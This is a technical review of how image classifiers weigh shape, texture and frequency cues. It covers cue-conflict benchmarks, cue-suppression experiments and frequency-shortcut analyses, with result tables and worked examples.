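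A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. Local patterns were no longer enough to classify the stylized images. The 9-pixel BagNet reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy on them, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. Training on stylized images also transferred much better to ordinary photographs than the reverse. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while the one trained on ordinary photographs reached 16.4% on stylized images.

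The researchers also report gains in robustness, but the evidence is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The network trained on stylized pictures coped better with nearly all the distortions they had used to compare people and networks, including phase noise but not blur. On a separate benchmark of 15 image corruptions, it did no better overall than the ordinary network (error scores of 77.3 and 76.7 respectively, where lower is better), so a high shape bias evidently isn't enough to make a network robust. A network trained on both stylized and ordinary pictures did improve, to 69.3.

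Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of texture bias in ordinary training. They first checked that CNNs can learn shape when the labels depend on it. In their most controlled test, each picture showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

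One cause of the texture bias is random cropping, a routine step in training. Each crop can cover as little as 8% of the photograph, and a crop that small may contain plenty of an animal's fur but none of its outline. Training ResNet-50 on central crops instead raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Randomly changing the colour, blur and noise of the images also raised it. Combining these random changes with larger crops and longer training raised shape bias to 62.2% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%. Changing the training objective or architecture had less effect. Hermann and colleagues could also identify shape from the hidden layers of texture-biased networks.

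### Where scores stand now

Later networks have a higher shape bias. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, report a shape bias of about 60% for a large vision transformer from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with their captions. They also tested vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model and answer questions in text. These scored between 52.9% and 73.8% on the multiple-choice version of the task. The researchers could bring scores as low as 49% or as high as 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt. Rewording the prompt doesn't change the image network, so the score of such a system isn't a fixed property of its vision. The models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024.

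The highest shape-bias scores from ordinary classifier designs come from changing the quality of the images as training proceeds. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated how human sight matures between birth and age 25. The network first trains on blurred, low-contrast, nearly colourless images, which gradually become normal. To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, they delete every frequency component whose strength falls below a threshold, and they lower the threshold as the simulated age increases.

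On a dataset of 1.5 million pictures, one version of this training gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 70%, compared with 34% for standard training, and slightly raised its accuracy. A more extreme version reached 90%, about the same as four-year-old children. Most of the increase came from the contrast step, which alone produced a shape bias of 73%. Blur alone, which earlier studies had emphasised, produced only 41%. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong low-frequency components carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry little beyond uniform texture.

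| Observer or network | Shape bias | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | 17% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| AlexNet | 43% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, altered crops, colour, blur and noise | 62% | Hermann and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| CLIP, large transformer | about 60% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
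| Vision-language models | 53–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, developmental training | 70–90% | Lu and colleagues |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the studies don't all compute the score the same way. Lu and colleagues, for example, take the median over the 16 categories.

Researchers now set other pairs of cues against each other in the same way. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, built seven such conflicts for current vision-language models. One repeats Oppenheim and Lim's demonstration by combining the phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another. People followed the phases 97.4% of the time, and the four models reported in most detail did so at least 99.4% of the time. When a printed word contradicted the object behind it, the same four models followed the object between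 56.7% and 93.4% of the time.

### Can a viewer make out both cues?

A cue-conflict test is fair only if both cues are visible. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the style-transfer images often don't meet this requirement.

The first check was whether the "shape" in these pictures behaves like shape. If it does, the categories that networks recognise well by shape in the conflict pictures should also be recognised well as silhouettes and as edge drawings. The results for the conflict pictures matched those for the edge drawings but not those for the silhouettes, so the test seems to measure local contours more than global shape. Recognition of the textures also correlated with recognition of the pure shape pictures, which suggests that the textures contain some shape information. The bottle texture, for example, is a crowd of bottles,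 so it contains many small bottle shapes.

The two cues also differ in how easy they are to recognise. In one picture, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keyboard can't be seen. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify the shape in some pictures and the texture in others, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For the conflict pictures, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

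This makes the human score of 96% harder to interpret. People may choose the shape partly because they cannot tell what the texture is, which would also explain why participants who had to report the texture kept reporting the shape. People recognised almost all of the original texture photographs, so the difficulty must arise when style transfer blends the two pictures. The gap between people and networks remains, since both saw the same images, but part of it may reflect what each can recognise in a badly blended picture rather than what each prefers when both cues are clear.

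### What the ratio leaves out

Even with perfect images, the shape bias would not show how often a network gets shapes or textures right. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right.

Published results contain a milder version of this problem. The ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained with altered crops, colour, blur and noise has a shape bias of 62.2%, close to the 61.6% average for the vision-language models that Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested. But the ResNet-50 named either the shape or the texture on only 61.6% of the pictures, compared with 78.9% for the vision-language models. The ResNet-50 therefore named the shape correctly 38% of the time, and the vision-language models about 49% of the time.

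The ratio can also rise because a network gets worse at recognizing textures. When Hermann and colleagues raised ResNet-50's ratio from 19.5% to 62.2%, the share of images it classified correctly by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, while the share it classified correctly by texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. If only the shape share had changed, the ratio would have risen to just 44%.

A network that guesses at random among the 16 categories will match the shape and the texture equally often, giving it a shape bias of 50%, more than twice that of ResNet-50. This may explain an odd result reported by Kim and colleagues. When they stored the weights of trained ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, ImageNet accuracy fell and shape bias rose. A drift towards guessing would raise the shape bias of any network that starts well below 50%.

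Their last objection is that restricting the allowed answers can credit a network with using a cue that didn't determine its first choice. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", its second "cat" and its third "dog", a test that only allows "cat" and "dog" records "cat". Across the ImageNet-trained CNNs in their study, an average of 4% of answers to the conflict pictures matched the shape and 21% the texture when every label was available. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. A shape bias computed from these averages would be 16% with all labels and 40% with restricted labels.

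One defence of restricting the classifier to 16 categories is that people also chose among 16 icons, and comparing the two requires giving them the same options. But the score then describes a forced choice among 16 categories, while an ImageNet classifier normally chooses among 1,000 classes.

### A benchmark without conflict

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. Each of its 6,000 images is designed to present a single cue as purely as possible. Ten classes test shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten test texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Human agreement is much higher than on the cue-conflict images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

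A network ranks all its labels for each picture, and the benchmark uses the rank $r_i$ of the correct one:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label ranked second scores 1/2 and one ranked hundredth scores 1/100, whereas accuracy would count both as wrong. The benchmark reports this score, called sensitivity, separately for shape and texture. It also reports a preference, which is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

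Some familiar conclusions change under REFINED-BIAS. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, so it favours neither cue, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. Adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to tiny changes designed to fool it, strongly raises the shape bias on the conflict pictures but has no significant effect on the preference in REFINED-BIAS. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tend to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Two families of large transformers, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, show a consistent shape preference on REFINED-BIAS, whereas the conflict pictures give no clear result for OpenCLIP.

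Kim and colleagues say that their benchmark still measures cue preference, only more precisely, but this seems to stretch the word "preference". If a network never has to choose between two cues, its results can show how well it recognises each one, but not which it would follow when they conflict. The shape and texture pictures also come from different classes, so a preference of 0.49 depends on how hard each set is to recognise. Replacing the hourglasses with objects that are harder to recognise would lower every network's shape preference. Comparing networks on the same pictures is therefore safer than claiming that a network's preference is above or below 0.5.

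### Seeing the whole object

Style transfer also adds texture to the background, which was white in the original photograph. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture outside the object and retested 86 networks, using a version of the shape bias that corrects for accuracy. Shape-bias scores rose consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as the one that stylized training produces on the standard images.

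The networks were unchanged, so a good part of the measured texture bias comes from how much of the frame the texture fills. This fits the finding by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues that a network's answers depend more on a circle's colour when the circle is larger, and the weaker texture bias on filled silhouettes, which have white backgrounds. Removing the surrounding texture also makes the outline stand out more, so the drop in texture bias could come from a weaker texture cue, a stronger shape cue, or both.

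Doshi and colleagues then directly measured whether networks can use the arrangement of an object's parts. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square tiles form, for instance, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Because both pictures use the same tiles, recognising both animals requires some sensitivity to how the tiles are arranged. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing succeeds on about 1.2% of pairs.

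ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right, and the best transformers approached human performance. ImageNet accuracy does little to determine the result. For example, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 23.6% of the pairs right with an ImageNet accuracy of 76.4%, while one of the same size trained on pictures and their accompanying text got 77.8% right with an ImageNet accuracy of 75.0%.

Across the 86 networks, this score had a correlation of 0.64 with the shape bias, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Stylized training and adversarial training both raised the shape bias substantially but improved performance on the anagrams little or not at all, so a network can evidently learn to disregard texture without learning to process objects as wholes.

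BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which Doshi and colleagues take as evidence that networks can't solve the task from small features along the seams between tiles. This control is slightly weak because the largest BagNet squares are 33 pixels wide, while the tiles are 64. A network that used medium-sized features across the seams, without taking in the whole animal, might still do better than a BagNet.

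A different test supports the same conclusion about stylized training. Lu and colleagues used pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as a forest or a city, together form a larger object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the larger object in 8.7% of the pictures, a ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred pictures did so in 14.3%, and their most shape-biased developmental network did so in 36.2%. They warn that a high score on cue-conflict images does not necessarily mean that a network processes shape.

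### What a score of 22% supports

When ResNet-50 labels a style-transfer image by either its shape or its texture, the label matches the texture almost 80% of the time. This result measures cue preference in images where texture fills the frame and the network must pick one of 16 labels. It does not show how much the network relies on texture in ordinary photographs.

The earlier toy classifier, $z = 2s + 3t$, and a second one that ignores shape, $z = 3t$, both follow the texture in every conflict, so both have a shape bias of 0%. Without texture, the first still classifies every picture correctly, while the second can only guess. An experimenter has to remove a cue to tell them apart, and researchers who have done so with real networks have reached a different conclusion about how much texture matters.

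## Removing one cue at a time, and why the results disagree

Cue suppression means weakening one kind of cue in ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remains. One of Kim and colleagues' objections to cue-conflict images was that the results depend on how well an algorithm blends two cues. Cue suppression avoids this problem because it doesn't add a second object's texture. In September 2025, Burgert and colleagues used this method and concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs rely mostly on local shape. In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues used it with different image operations and concluded that CNNs rely more on texture.

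### Shuffling, filtering and removing colour

To weaken shape cues, Burgert and colleagues cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the patches. A 3×3 grid gives patches about 75 pixels wide, so a dog's head may stay intact while its legs end up somewhere else. They call this suppressing global shape. A 6×6 grid gives patches about 37 pixels wide and also breaks up the head, which they call suppressing local shape.

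A bilateral filter weakened texture by replacing each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur, but outlines stay fairly sharp because the filter hardly mixes colours across a strong edge. Converting the pictures to greyscale removed colour.

The test set had 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any picture. It appeared for 200 milliseconds and was followed by a noise pattern. Participants answered by clicking on a written category name. The cue-conflict experiment had used silhouette icons instead, and Burgert and colleagues suspected that these had made people more likely to answer by shape.

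The table gives the retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

| Observer or network | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
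| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from shuffling small patches, in a 6×6 grid, than from any other change. But it lost slightly more from the texture filter than from shuffling large patches, so only the 6×6 result suggests that the model relies more on shape than on texture.

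The two ResNet-50s have the same design but retain 28% and 62% without local shape, so training matters a lot. Newer networks aren't always better, as EfficientNet shows. The CLIP transformer comes closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet is slightly closer.

Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring rule. A network had to give the correct category a probability above 0.5, while people only had to pick the right name. When the researchers instead accepted each network's top answer, retained accuracy without local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75%, about the human level, for ConvNeXt V2.

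The researchers also trained ResNet-50s on 15 datasets, five each of everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. Shuffling reduced accuracy the most on everyday photographs. Most of the medical classifiers depended heavily on colour, which is plausible for skin lesions and stained tissue. The satellite and aerial classifiers lost a lot of accuracy without texture, and many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, are surface patterns more than objects.

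The networks in this comparison also differed in training, because most of the photograph networks started from ImageNet weights and the others started from scratch. Starting the satellite networks from ImageNet weights reduced their performance losses from texture or colour suppression by up to 20%, but the overall pattern remained.

### Are the operations equally strong?

A network may lose more accuracy from shuffling than from filtering because it relies more on shape, or because shuffling destroys more of the picture. Burgert and colleagues used four measures to check what their operations removed. Two of them, local variation in brightness and energy at high frequencies, track texture. The other two track shape by comparing the edges and brightness gradients of the altered picture with those of the original. By the average of each pair, the 6×6 shuffle removed most of the shape (18%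 remained) but none of the texture, while the bilateral filter removed only about half of the texture (52% remained) and left 80% of the shape.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much this imbalance matters. Suppose a network adds up shape and texture evidence with weights $w_s$ and $w_t$, and that the measured percentages are the shares of evidence each edit removes. Shuffling then removes $0.82\,w_s$ from the score, while filtering removes $0.20\,w_s + 0.48\,w_t$. Shuffling does more damage whenever $w_t$ is less than about $1.3\,w_s$, so a network that relies moderately more on texture would still look shape-reliant. In this model, the imbalance could reverse a close result but is unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one between 28% and 80%.

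Jiang and colleagues object to taking those percentages at face value. When they shifted pictures sideways by five pixels, the two shape measures dropped sharply, even though every object remained recognisable. The measures can detect whether an operation changed edges or fine detail, but they can't show how much information about the category it destroyed.

### The Semantic Degradation Index

Jiang and colleagues propose a common scale for this damage, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). It estimates how much harder the categories are to separate after an operation, using fixed image statistics rather than a trained network.

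1. They shrink each picture to 128×128 pixels and divide it into regions at three scales: the whole picture, a 2×2 grid and a 4×4 grid. That makes 21 regions.
2. In each region and colour channel, they apply a wavelet transform, which splits the picture into patterns of different coarseness and orientation, as Fourier analysis does, but also records where each pattern lies. The logarithms of the pattern strengths (plus one) form a long list of numbers for each picture.
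3. Using only the unaltered pictures, they compress each list to at most 512 numbers and then find the combinations, at most 15, that best separate the 16 categories. Each picture is now a point in a space with up to 15 dimensions.
4. They place the altered pictures in the same space, without refitting anything, and compare how well the categories separate before and after.

Write $\mathbf z_i$ for the point that represents picture $i$, $\boldsymbol\mu_k$ for the mean of the $n_k$ pictures in category $k$, and $\boldsymbol\mu$ for the mean of all the pictures. The scatter between categories and the scatter within them are

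$$S_B=\sum_k n_k\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_k-\boldsymbol\mu\rVert^2,\qquad S_W=\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\lVert\mathbf z_i-\boldsymbol\mu_k\rVert^2$$

and, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$J=\frac{S_B}{S_W},\qquad \text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

For example, suppose two cats are at positions 3 and 5 on a line and two elephants are at −3 and −5. The category means are 4 and −4, so $S_B=64$, $S_W=4$ and $J=16$. If blurring moves the cats to 1 and 3 and the elephants to −1 and −3, $S_B$ falls to 16 while $S_W$ stays at 4. $J$ falls to 4, so the SDI is 0.75. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as separable as they were before blurring.

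Jiang and colleagues selected 800 pictures by Burgert and colleagues' procedure but changed both main operations. They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, which averages all nearby pixels whatever their colour, and shape with grid distortion, which stretches and squeezes different parts of the picture. They ran both at many strengths, and each setting gave one SDI value and one retained accuracy per network. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4) retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for stronger reliance on texture than on shape, at least under these operations.

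### Why the conclusion reversed

Most of the reversal seems to come from changing the operations rather than from matching the damage. Jiang and colleagues also report results for one representative setting of each operation, without matching. ResNet-50 retained 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. Three of the other four CNNs also did worse under blur, while EfficientNet did slightly better. The strengths in that comparison are arbitrary, but the results show that blur can do more damage than distortion even without matching.

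The table shows how the operations differ. Its second and third columns each give the average of two of the four low-level measures used earlier.

| Operation | Texture left | Shape left | ResNet-50's retained accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 patch shuffle | 100% | 18% | 28% | Burgert and colleagues |
| Grid distortion | 81% | 12% | 72% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% | 80% | Burgert and colleagues |
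| Gaussian blur | 35% | 68% | 64% | Jiang and colleagues |

The two groups scored answers differently and may not have used the same trained ResNet-50, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the two shape operations differ by 44 percentage points, compared with only 16 for the two texture operations, and the shape operation that leaves less measured shape harms performance far less.

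The results probably disagree because the two shape operations preserve different features. Grid distortion bends contours but keeps neighbouring pieces joined, so an ear becomes crooked but stays whole, whereas a 6×6 shuffle cuts it up. If CNNs rely on contours within small regions, as Burgert and colleagues argue, distortion leaves much of that cue intact. Distortion is then more like the 3×3 shuffle, and removing texture left the standard ResNet-50 with slightly less accuracy than the 3×3 shuffle did. On this reading, the measurements are compatible, and the groups differ mostly in what they mean by removing shape.

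### Can the index be trusted?

The SDI addresses a real problem, but one weakness is that Jiang and colleagues fit the space and calculate its clean baseline on the same 800 pictures. With up to 512 numbers per picture, the fit can reflect chance patterns in those pictures as well as real differences between categories.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 512 numbers were pure noise, with no information about the category. The fitted space would still give a $J$ of about 1.9 on the pictures used for fitting, but about 0.02 on fresh ones. Swapping in the fresh pictures would give an SDI of 0.99, even though there was no category information to lose. The actual error must be smaller, because the real features aren't noise and an altered picture still resembles its original. But some of the "damage" the SDI measures may be the loss of chance patterns in the pictures used for fitting.

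Matching on the index may also bias the comparison towards the reported result. The features record where each wavelet pattern lies, so moving a pattern changes them even when the picture stays recognisable, and grid distortion mostly moves patterns. If the index overstates the damage from distortion, matching on it pairs a mild distortion with a strong blur, and blur will look worse even for a network that uses both cues equally. The five-pixel shift would be a good check, because it should barely change a sound index.

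Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of category separation, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of measure. They say their conclusions do depend on the operations, models, dataset and features they chose. Using handcrafted features matters because a trained network may use category information that wavelet statistics capture badly, and ignore information that those statistics capture well.

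### Side effects

Blur removes fine contours as well as texture. A strong enough blur erases the spokes of a bicycle wheel, for example, which most people would call part of the bicycle's shape. On Burgert and colleagues' gradient measure, Gaussian blur preserves 58% of the original structure and the bilateral filter 86%. Some of the accuracy that CNNs lose under blur may therefore reflect reliance on fine contours rather than texture.

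Shuffling adds straight edges where unrelated patches meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying the two-pixel-wide patch boundaries from a shuffled picture onto the intact original.

| Network and grid | Boundaries only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard, 4×4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard, 8×8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern, 4×4 | 87% | 84% |
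| ResNet-50, modern, 8×8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXt V2, 8×8 | 91% | 35% |

They conclude, correctly, that the artificial edges can't explain the whole effect, but the edges clearly do a lot of harm. On an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 lost almost half its accuracy on pictures whose patches had not moved. For the modern ResNet-50 on a 4×4 grid, the boundaries alone were nearly as harmful as the full shuffle. The boundaries also interrupt real contours a little, so this control somewhat overstates the effect of the added edges. The researchers did not run it on the 6×6 grid, so the 28% can't be corrected directly.

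Modern training often pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, or blanks out a rectangle, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this could prepare a network for shuffled patches. If the modern ResNet-50 had only got used to artificial edges, it should have coped much better than the standard one with the 8×8 boundaries in the same control test. It scored only slightly higher there (55% against 54%) but did far better on the full shuffle, so its advantage more likely comes from practice at recognising objects from fragments.

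Redundant cues can also hide a classifier's reliance on each of them, as in the toy classifier that lost no accuracy until both shape and texture were gone. Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed two cues at once, using networks trained on ImageNet and then adapted to other photograph collections. Accuracy was highest when they spared only shape, lower when they spared only texture, and close to zero when they spared only colour. This is the right kind of test for redundancy, and it supports their conclusion. But the imbalance between the operations still affects the results, because the filter used to make the "shape only" pictures leaves half the texture.

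The choice of photographs also affects the results. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the pictures that a trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. A network that classifies a picture confidently can lose some evidence without changing its decision, so this selection probably makes networks look more robust than they are on typical photographs.

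The researchers' own results on all 1,000 ImageNet classes fit this suspicion. Retained accuracy without texture averaged 62%, compared with 80% on the selected pictures. Without local shape it averaged 24%, close to the earlier 28%. Telling 1,000 classes apart is also a finer task than telling 16 apart, and texture may matter more for separating dog breeds than dogs from trucks. The ranking still held for 88% of the classes. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among the classes with unusually low reliance on local shape.

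### Squares, circles and the claim that design is to blame

Kayyam's *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, avoids natural photographs. Kayyam objects that suppressing a cue leaves some of it behind, and that cue-conflict images spread texture over the background. Kayyam instead trained small networks on 28×28-pixel images in which every square was striped and every circle dotted, so shape or texture alone was enough to solve the task. The objects' size and position varied, so neither could serve as a shortcut.

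Kayyam then ran conflict and suppression tests on the same networks. All of them classified images almost perfectly when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks followed texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the two tests gave the same result. In its abstract, *Position* attributes most evidence of shape bias to local fragments rather than to the relations between an object's parts, and argues that texture bias comes from network design more than from data or training.

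The experiment is much stronger evidence that the networks rely more on texture than shape in this task than that their design is the cause. Kayyam included a network without convolutions, whose design doesn't favour nearby pixels, and it too did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause. Stylized training also raised ResNet-50's shape bias sharply without any change to its design. Kayyam replies that such training changes behaviour but not the underlying mechanism. That may be true, but the experiment with squares and circles doesn't test it.

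The suppression half of the experiment is also unbalanced. In the texture-only condition, texture fills the whole picture, whereas in training it covered only the object. Kayyam had a good reason for this, since a textured patch with any boundary would reveal a shape. But Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues had already found that a cue gains influence as it covers more of the picture.

The stimuli can't separate global from local shape either. A network can tell a square from a circle by detecting a single corner, without relating one side of the object to another.

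### Features a few dozen pixels wide

An older experiment scrambles a network's features instead of cutting up the picture. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, built networks with two stages. The first computes features from windows 11 to 227 pixels wide, and the second combines features from across the picture. Scrambling the features' positions between the two stages rearranges an object's parts without breaking them or adding edges.

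Scrambling most harmed networks that classified sketches, which have no surface texture, and least harmed those that classified animal photographs. ImageNet came in between, but its classes varied widely. With 11-pixel windows, some classes kept about 91% of their score after scrambling and others only 5%. Water towers and horse carts were among the most sensitive classes, and brain coral and zebras were among the least. A single label such as "texture-biased" therefore doesn't capture how much one network varies from class to class.

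Windows wider than 47 pixels brought little further improvement, even for sketches. Farahat and colleagues conclude that CNNs use the arrangement of parts, but only to build features of intermediate size. They found no evidence that the networks capture an object's global shape.

This fits the shuffling results. A 75-pixel patch from a 3×3 grid can contain a whole 47-pixel feature, but a 37-pixel patch from a 6×6 grid cannot, and ResNet-50's retained accuracy falls from 83% to 28% with the smaller patches. The networks and training differ, so the match is only suggestive. Splitting up these features would explain the drop, but it wouldn't settle whether they are "shape" or "texture".

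Burgert, Kayyam and Farahat and their co-workers agree that ordinary CNNs depend heavily on local information and make limited use of an object's overall arrangement, and Jiang and colleagues' results are compatible with this. All four works also allow that a network can be sensitive to shape and still follow texture when the two conflict. The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as shape. Burgert and colleagues treat a short stretch of contour as local shape, but Kayyam and colleagues don't consider it real shape. The dispute is also partly about design, since Jiang and colleagues' five transformers retained 84% under blur on average, against 68% for the five CNNs, but Burgert and colleagues' ViT did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training.

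Natural texture is a poor ground truth for testing an interpretability tool. Suppose a heat map highlights an elephant's skin. Whether that is correct depends on how much the classifier's decision relies on the skin, but the available methods of removing cues give different estimates, and none of them isolates skin. Retained accuracy is also an average over many pictures, while a heat map explains one decision. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture may depend on texture completely for some photographs and not at all for others.

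A cue that an experimenter can add and remove exactly, such as a small printed tag, avoids most of these problems. The pictures with and without the tag are otherwise identical, so any change in the output comes from the tag or from what it covers. The experimenter still has to measure that change for each network, because a network may not have learned to use the tag even if it predicts the label perfectly in training.

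## Frequency shortcuts in trained networks

Some shortcut cues, unlike a printed tag, have no location in the picture that someone could point to. A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies that is enough for a network to assign pictures to a particular class. The set may correspond to something visible, such as a zebra's stripes, or to a pattern that no viewer would notice. Researchers find these shortcuts by deleting frequencies from pictures and checking what the network still recognises.

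### Filtered pictures and swapped amplitudes

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) filtered CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs (32×32 pixels) in ten classes. One filter removed the high frequencies. Another removed a random tenth of all frequencies, the same ones in every picture. The objects were still easy to recognise by eye.

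A 200-layer network trained on the original photographs misclassified 5.2% of ordinary test pictures, 11.3% of the randomly filtered ones and 23.4% of those without high frequencies. A network trained on photographs without high frequencies misclassified only 7.1% of such test pictures. So the low frequencies contain enough information for about 93% accuracy, but the network trained on the original photographs reached only about 77% from them alone. Depth barely helped, since a 92-layer network misclassified 25.8% of the pictures without high frequencies.

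Jo and Bengio conclude that CNNs tend to learn surface statistics instead of high-level concepts. Their results support the narrower claim that these networks depend on the mix of frequencies in their training images. Filtering also adds faint ripples to the images, which could cause some of the errors when the network hasn't seen such ripples in training. Training on all three versions of the images together cut the error to between 5.4% and 7.3% on every test set, but Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the network any concepts.

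Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, repeated Oppenheim and Lim's hybrid demonstration on a CNN. They combined the phases of a revolver photograph with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image. People still see a revolver in the result, but the network classified it as a jigsaw puzzle. In some pairs of CIFAR-10 images, swapping the amplitudes also swapped the network's predictions.

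These selected examples show that a network can follow the amplitude donor, but not how often networks do. The vision-language models that Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues tested, by contrast, almost always followed the phases, and equalizing the power spectrum did little special harm to three ImageNet CNNs. The jigsaw may also be an unusually strong donor. Its regular grid of pieces concentrates amplitude in a few frequencies, so the swap could impose a visible grid on the revolver image.

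Chen and colleagues used the swap to train networks, giving each hybrid the label of the picture that supplied its phase. This method and a version that swaps amplitudes between two distorted copies of the same picture together reduced one network's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 27.5% to 9.1%. AugMix, which mixes ordinary distortions of a picture and doesn't swap amplitudes, reached 10.9%, so most of that gain doesn't require the swap.

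Relying too much on amplitude doesn't seem to explain why tiny adversarial changes fool networks. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, split adversarial and clean pictures into amplitudes and phases, then made hybrids that combined the adversarial amplitude with the clean phase, or the adversarial phase with the clean amplitude. Under one strong attack, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 1.1% of pictures correctly. Adding the hybrids with adversarial amplitudes to the training data raised this to 54.3%, and adding those with adversarial phases raised it to 57.0%.

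### Which frequencies a class needs

Jo and Bengio applied the same filters to all classes. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts in each class separately.

The first experiments used artificial images in four classes, one of which contained frequencies from only a quarter of the spectrum. Networks learned that class first, whether its frequencies were the lowest, the highest or in between. In classification, networks apparently start with whichever frequencies best separate the classes, whereas earlier work on curve fitting had found that they learn low frequencies first.

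For real photographs, the researchers used ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They compared the classes' average amplitude spectra, which can be computed without a network. Zebra pictures had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird pictures were weaker than the others at almost every frequency. ResNet-18 learned to distinguish these two classes early in training.

To find out which frequencies the trained network uses for a class, they followed four steps.

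1. Delete a single frequency from all the pictures of the class, and record how much the network's loss rises. (The loss is the penalty used in training, and it grows as the probability of the correct class falls.)
2. Repeat this for every frequency, and rank the frequencies by the rise in loss.
3. Keep the top 5%, which the researchers call the class's dominant frequency map.
4. Delete the other 95% from the test pictures of all ten classes, and count how many pictures receive the label of the class in question.

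The last step gives two rates. The true positive rate is the share of the class's pictures that the network still recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of other pictures that it wrongly assigns to the class.

| Network | Class | Recognised, full picture | Recognised, 5% of frequencies | Other pictures given this label, 5% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
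| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 | Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 4% |
| ResNet-18 | Ox | 92% | 2% | 3% |
| ResNet-18, stylized training | Zebra | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |
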